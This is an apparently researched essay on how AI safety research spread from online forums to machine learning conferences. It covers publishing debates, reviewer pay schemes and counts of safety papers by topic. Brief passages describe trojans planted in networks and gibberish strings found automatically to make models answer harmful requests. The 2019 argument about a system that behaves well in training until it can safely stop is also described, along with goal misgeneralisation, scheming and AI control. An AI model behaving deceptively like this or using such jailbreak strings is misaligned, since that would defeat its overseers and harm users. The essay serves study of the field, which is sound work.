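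The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the same conference, shows how a forum worry could become a task with a score. *ML Safety Newsletter 5* (2022) advertised it to readers of the Alignment Forum. A trojan is a hidden behavior planted in a neural network that otherwise works normally until a particular trigger appears. Forum writers had long worried about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop behaving well. The two problems look alike from outside, but the organisers can mark answers in the competition because they know which networks contain trojans, while nobody can do the same for a motive that a system has developed by itself.

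In 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme of about $20 million that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. But according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, federal agencies still have limited interest in funding alignment research, and most organisations in the field turn to private donors.

Language models probably mattered more than any of this. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could check whether a widely used AI system would follow its designers' intentions, and after Meta and others released models with downloadable weights, academics could examine the internals of such systems. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to search automatically for strings of apparent gibberish that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the same strings also worked on ChatGPT. The method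 came from research on adversarial examples, the main topic at SafeML in 2019. Much of the growth in safety research after 2022 could therefore come from people who already had the relevant skills and had never needed the forums.

Students also entered the field. The publication Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

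### The coin at the end of the level

One idea moved from the forums to a main conference. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published "Risks from Learned Optimization" as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum. They argued that training selects a system for its behavior, and that a system can behave well in training while pursuing a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. If the two goals lead to the same actions throughout training, the designers will see no difference. The worst case they described was a system that understands it is in training and behaves as its designers want until it can safely stop.

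Lauro Langosco and colleagues, including Krueger, tested the milder part of this in an experiment they presented at ICML in 2022. They used CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates a new level each time and rewards the agent for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and watched what a trained agent did.

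The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided monsters, but it ran to the end of the level and often went straight past the coin. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remained capable but pursued a different goal from the intended one. They distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which a system becomes incompetent in new surroundings.

The researchers also found that when they put the coin in a random place in even a few per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. That is encouraging, but they knew which two goals had coincided in training. A company training a general-purpose model would have to guess which of its intentions coincided with something else in the data.

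The CoinRun experiment supports only part of the 2019 argument. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with a system that represents a goal internally and searches for ways to achieve it. A habit of running to the right would explain most of what the CoinRun agent did, and the game did not test whether the agent could deceive anyone. The experiment gave conference reviewers a result they could reproduce, about a failure that did not depend on any view of superintelligence.

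### What researchers found convincing

Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested how machine learning researchers responded to arguments about AI safety. They randomly chose authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021 and asked roughly 28 of them to read or watch eight introductions to the subject. The participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

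Steinhardt's essays "More Is Different for AI" ranked highest, followed by a talk by Gates and a piece by the language researcher Sam Bowman. The two lowest-ranked were an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard and a talk by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power, both favourites among people already worried about AI risk. Participants often complained about philosophical or speculative arguments and too much emphasis on existential risk. They wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence.

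One reader of the results objected that the popular texts might be popular because they said less about existential risk. A gentler introduction could attract more researchers but lead them to work on problems that matter less for that risk. The survey can't settle this, because Gates and Burns asked whether people liked and agreed with a text and did not measure how far it changed their minds. It was also a small pilot, everyone saw the material in a fixed order, and one of the highest-rated items was by one of the people running the survey. Even so, the two audiences differed enough to explain why a forum writer's best argument might fail to persuade a reviewer.

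### Whether to publish at all

Some forum researchers saw no reason to publish at machine learning conferences. In 2023 Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, posted a stylised account on LessWrong of conversations with safety researchers outside academia. When Krueger urged them to publish at these conferences, they replied that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write conference papers, and that they were too busy to learn.

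Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read and assess. Experts whom the authors had never met might then contribute, and interest among machine learning researchers was already rising. More cynically, Krueger suggested that not publishing protects a researcher's position, because newcomers must ask that researcher about the work and nobody more skilled shows that it is wrong.

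Commenters first disputed the claim that forums kept outsiders away from the research. They pointed out that forum posts are free to read, while many journals charge for access, but also that someone who only posts online is more likely to lose credit for an idea. The stronger objection was that academic publishing would take time away from research. One full-time alignment researcher estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a conference would cut the amount of real research by half or more. Thousands of academics already had to publish to keep their funding, and it was unclear what a dozen more would add.

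Another commenter, who wrote for both audiences, answered that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The commenter also thought reviewers would quickly dismiss a good deal of forum work as incomplete or as a repeat of papers the writers had never read. The argument describes the incentives fairly, but it doesn't show that the benefit of publishing outweighs the loss to the field when a good researcher gets half as much done. The answer probably varies by project. An experiment like CoinRun loses little when written up for ICML, while an unfinished conceptual argument may lose the parts that made it interesting.

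Several people favoured preprints as a compromise, though they disagreed about how easy it was to get a forum post onto arXiv, the main preprint server. Moderators had rejected some posts that looked hastily converted. One commenter described two posts that had needed substantial rewriting before they were accepted.

Transformer, a publication on AI, later made a broader case against insularity. It reported complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. It also cited "Lessons from a Chimp", which compares research on "scheming" AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted a result read too much into what the animals did. "Lessons from a Chimp" takes the risk of scheming seriously and calls for stricter evidence of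 it. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field Transformer was criticising.

Formal review has serious faults too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". ICLR's 2025 timetable allowed nearly four months between deadline and decision. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them were using ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML published a statement condemning the practice.

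### Research on company websites

AI companies have a third outlet, their own websites. Since 2021, Anthropic has published much of its best-known interpretability research on its Transformer Circuits site without going through a conference. For at least one of these papers, on how neural networks pack many concepts into few neurons, it invited outside researchers to add comments and replications. Their contributions were a real check on the paper, although Anthropic chose the researchers.

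Companies also decide which research their staff can publish. Transformer reports that from around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tightened this control as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewing drafts, and said most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. Researchers who expected a refusal sometimes didn't start the project. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company, so they can't show how much research has been withheld. But they describe a problem that forums and conferences can't correct, because outsiders can't review papers that companies don't release.

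### Paying for faster review

In January 2021 Adam Shimi, a regular writer on the Alignment Forum, proposed a journal of AI alignment for work that did not fit existing machine learning venues. Nobody started one at the time. The closest attempt was ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, whose organisers offered reviewers of its proceedings $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The total came to about $850 per paper.

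One of these abstracts gives newcomers information about forum research that a karma score could not. Abram Demski had submitted a paper on updateless decision theory, which originated on LessWrong in 2009 and under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Demski proved that under certain conditions such an agent does not want to rewrite itself. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained why a definition of a fair decision problem might be the paper's more important contribution. He also warned that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. One weakness the organisers noticed in their scheme was that reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards.

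Some of the same people organise the Alignment Journal. Under one provisional pay scale, a reviewer gets $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for excellent work. The reviewer gets another $100 for each week saved from a four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The organisers acknowledge that outsiders may see this as a way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money, but they think it is worth trying because a typical paper costs at least $50,000 to produce.

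In 2026, the editors of *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone that October. They named Kosoy and Hadfield-Menell to the senior editorial board and Christiano as an adviser, so the journal now brings together people from MIRI, CHAI and OpenAI's early safety work. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. They will normally reject new benchmarks, capability tests that add no theory, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. Much of the safety research that conferences began accepting after 2021 therefore falls outside the journal's scope.

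## What the counts of forum and conference work show

None of the datasets below can show how much safety research moved from forums to conferences. That would require applying one definition of safety research to both outlets in every year. It would also require matching posts with the papers that grew out of them, because the same result can appear on the Alignment Forum in spring, as a preprint in summer and at NeurIPS in December. The fullest conference count leaves out forum posts, though its compilers say they might add them later.

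There is especially little data on the forums. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports that users published 5,330 posts on the site in 2022. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* gives 6,264 for 2023, and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* gives 4,826 for 2024. These totals cover every subject on the site, including iron deficiency and partner dancing, and one subject can grow without the others. Posts about AI increased sharply from April 2022 while posts on other subjects held steady. Safety research on the site could therefore have risen or fallen in 2024, even though the total fell. None of these sources gives yearly totals for the Alignment Forum up to 2025, and adding its posts to LessWrong's would count them twice, because every Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong. Any ratio of forum posts to conference papers would therefore be a guess.

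### Two early datasets

In 2020 two researchers compiled a bibliography of work on the safety of transformative AI. They tried to find every conventional paper that safety organisations had produced since 2016, and found about 360. They also collected 358 web items, of which 161 (45%) were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. They didn't search for web items systematically, so the 45% describes only the items they happened to find.

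Their count of technical papers fell in 2020, and they could not explain why. The possible causes they considered were the pandemic, a move towards blog posts, and organisations not yet having listed their latest work. Yearly comparisons were also difficult because they dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper that Nate Soares co-wrote, was online by 2017 but counted towards 2020.

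Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, built on this bibliography. They gathered 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and found that the number of forum posts kept rising while arXiv papers dropped steeply after 2019. They suspected that the drop came from their sources, because most of the reading lists they had used dated from 2020 or earlier and they had added too few newer papers by hand to make up the difference.

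To find the missing papers, Kirchner and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. The classifier used a numerical summary of each title and abstract. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

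The correction shows that the decline was an artefact, but it is a less reliable measure of growth. Given an alignment paper and another paper that it might cite, the classifier would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four. It would also make more mistakes as the AI section grew. If it wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated papers and the section went from 2,000 papers a year to 10,000, false matches would rise from 100 to 500 even if nobody did any more alignment research.

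The most useful result is that theoretical work, including the foundations of alignment and the study of human values, tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on reinforcement learning and language models tended to be on arXiv. Kirchner and colleagues found this by having a program sort the texts into five groups by similarity and then naming the groups themselves. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the opening paragraphs instead, and the program may partly have sorted the texts by style.

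The authors also differed between groups. Stuart Armstrong wrote or co-wrote 154 of the 988 articles on foundations. Sergey Levine, a robot learning researcher at Berkeley, was the most prolific author in the group on reinforcement learning agents, with 55 articles. So even in 2022, a good part of what counted as alignment research on arXiv came from people who had built their careers in machine learning.

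### The rise at three conferences

The most complete set of conference counts covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts. The four classes were safety, reliability and explanation, ethics, and general work on capabilities.

| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
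|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The conferences themselves grew quickly, which accounts for some of the rise. Between 2021 and 2025:

- safety papers rose from 31 to 744, or 24-fold;
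- all accepted papers rose from 4,674 to 12,249, or 2.6-fold;
- the share of safety papers therefore rose about 9-fold (24 ÷ 2.6).

If the share had stayed at its 2021 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 81 safety papers in 2025. The size of the increase depends heavily on the small starting number. If the model had missed ten safety papers in 2021, the true increase would still be very large, but 18-fold instead of 24-fold.

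The series leaves out workshops such as SafeML, so it understates how much safety research people were presenting early on.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, the year CHAI was founded, but safety papers still made up less than 1% of the total in 2021. The share rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, when it almost tripled. Most papers at the 2024 conferences were written after ChatGPT was released, which supports the view that language models drove most of the growth.

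### A second count with the same method

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covered ten venues, adding AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics to the three conferences discussed above. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share was 1.5% in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024, almost the same as at the three conferences discussed above.

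This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two projects had used different methods and papers. Both used DeepSeek models to sort papers into four classes with nearly identical names, based on titles and abstracts. They also covered many of the same papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supplied 59% of Silva's collection, and both projects have the same 2023 total for those three conferences, 6,619. If the DeepSeek models tend to misread a certain kind of abstract, both counts will contain the same error.

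Silva did check the labels against those of Gemma, a model from a different family. At the first stage, which decided whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, Gemma agreed on 98% of papers, after weighting. At the second stage, the DeepSeek model judged whether safety was a main aim of the paper or a side note. Gemma agreed with it 85% of the time, but most papers pass this test, so the two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the researchers reviewed the 34 disagreements and sided with DeepSeek in 29. These checks make it unlikely that the rise comes from a quirk of one model, but they can't show whether the definition was a good one, because Gemma worked from the same instructions.

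The same data include papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 over the period, but their share stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety overtook ethics in 2025, so its growth was not just part of a general increase in work on AI harms.

### What counts as a safety paper

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition of safety, which included making systems robust to unfamiliar inputs and explaining what they do, whether or not the systems were especially capable. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 venues for keywords. The safety keywords matched 41% of a sample of unrelated papers, so they had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, remove irrelevant results. This left 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, of which 2,874 contained only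 safety keywords.

Silva compared the two sets of labels on papers that appear in both collections. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety. Under the narrower definition:

- 27% still counted as safety;
- 31% counted as reliability or explanation;
- 32% counted as general machine learning, often because they used words like "safe" in another sense;
- 10% counted as ethics.

Adding the reliability class back would therefore raise the share of papers that qualify from 27% to 58%. The two studies' labels matched much more often on ethics, where 81% of papers kept their label.

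The total depends on coverage as well as on how broad the definition is. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition than Silva, but their 2,874 papers are not many more than Silva's 2,182. Their count included no papers from ICML or NeurIPS in 2025, when the numbers were rising fastest, and their method could find only papers that contained a listed keyword.

The broad definition, like "Concrete Problems", includes work that did not come from the forums. The narrow one is better for tracing the forums' particular concerns, but it can exaggerate growth. Silva's rules count an attack on a language model as safety work but an attack on an ordinary image classifier as reliability work. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, perhaps with much the same technique, would be counted as doing safety work only in 2025. Some of the rise must come from such changes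 of target, but neither count shows how much.

The boundary also affects which topics the early field seems to have studied most. In the three-conference count, resistance to adversarial examples was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's data, research on understanding models already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020.

Silva chose the narrow definition to criticise it, arguing that a field claiming to protect humanity has defined safety in a way that leaves out harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the sorting rules class most work on social bias as ethics. But Silva also recorded the vocabulary of the abstracts, whatever their class, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in terms of safety. For example, researchers who found that filters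 for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English presented this as an ethical problem, even though the filters are a safety measure.

### Who wrote the papers

The three-conference count also records papers' ties to safety organisations, training programmes and funders, based on a search of first pages and acknowledgements for a list of names. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable full text did, or 16%. The tracked organisations were producing far more than before, but researchers without a recorded tie accounted for most of the growth.

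The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the compilers counted only organisations on their list and estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for the missed affiliations would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%.

The list also includes organisations that are far from the forums. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the compilers assigned each paper to the organisation that led it, MATS came first with 48, followed by Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, with 46 and DeepMind with 42. They admit that they credited Mila more generously than the companies. Among funders, Open Philanthropy is thanked in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

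This is the best evidence that a separate academic literature developed alongside the forum work. But it measures money and employment, and ideas can spread without either. Alignment training, the second-largest topic, includes methods derived from the 2017 work on learning from human preferences by Christiano, Amodei and others. A university group that improves such a method today may have no tie to any safety organisation and may never have read a forum post. Whether its paper belongs to the forums' legacy depends on how far back one traces the idea. The compilers suggest a citation analysis, which would help, but they have not done one.

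### What the papers study

Both counts assign each safety paper one main topic. The table shows the largest topics and several that forum writers have discussed at length.

| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva, ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 422 |
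| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the harm a disloyal model can do) | 9 | 2 |

At the three conferences, interpretability, alignment training and the two attack-related topics make up 73% of safety papers. These subjects suit a conference because a researcher can download a model, change something and report a score. In Silva's study, 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1% studied people.

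Agent foundations, the core of MIRI's programme, fell from 18% of the safety papers Silva counted in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers changed little, from about 6 to about 8, but conferences accepted many more safety papers on other topics.

Some topics appear rare partly because each paper was assigned only one main topic. A paper that examines a model's internals for signs of deception could count as either interpretability or scheming, and it probably goes to the larger group. The two counts differ fivefold on dangerous-capability evaluations, though the inclusion of 2026 may explain some of the gap. Silva also left out tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers would naturally submit new tests of what a model can do. Because the totals match, the three-conference count probably left out NeurIPS's track too. Evaluations are therefore probably more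 common at conferences than the table implies. But sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain why only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about control.

Where authors choose to publish probably explains more. Kirchner and colleagues had already found that work on foundations mostly stayed on the forum, and some of its authors saw no reason to send it anywhere else. Control shows a similar gap. LessWrong users voted "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion" the best post of 2023, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. A post on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, came sixteenth, but the three conferences have accepted only 5 papers on that subject. Control and model organisms are also new subjects, so researchers have had only a few conference cycles to submit to.

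Reviewers' taste is the hardest explanation to assess, because every dataset here contains only accepted papers. The machine learning researchers whom Gates and Burns surveyed disliked speculative arguments, which suggests that a theoretical paper on scheming would be harder to get accepted than a paper reporting an attack's success rate. If reviewers were turning theoretical papers away, many of these papers would appear among the rejections. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions with their reviews, so someone could run the same classifier on them to check.
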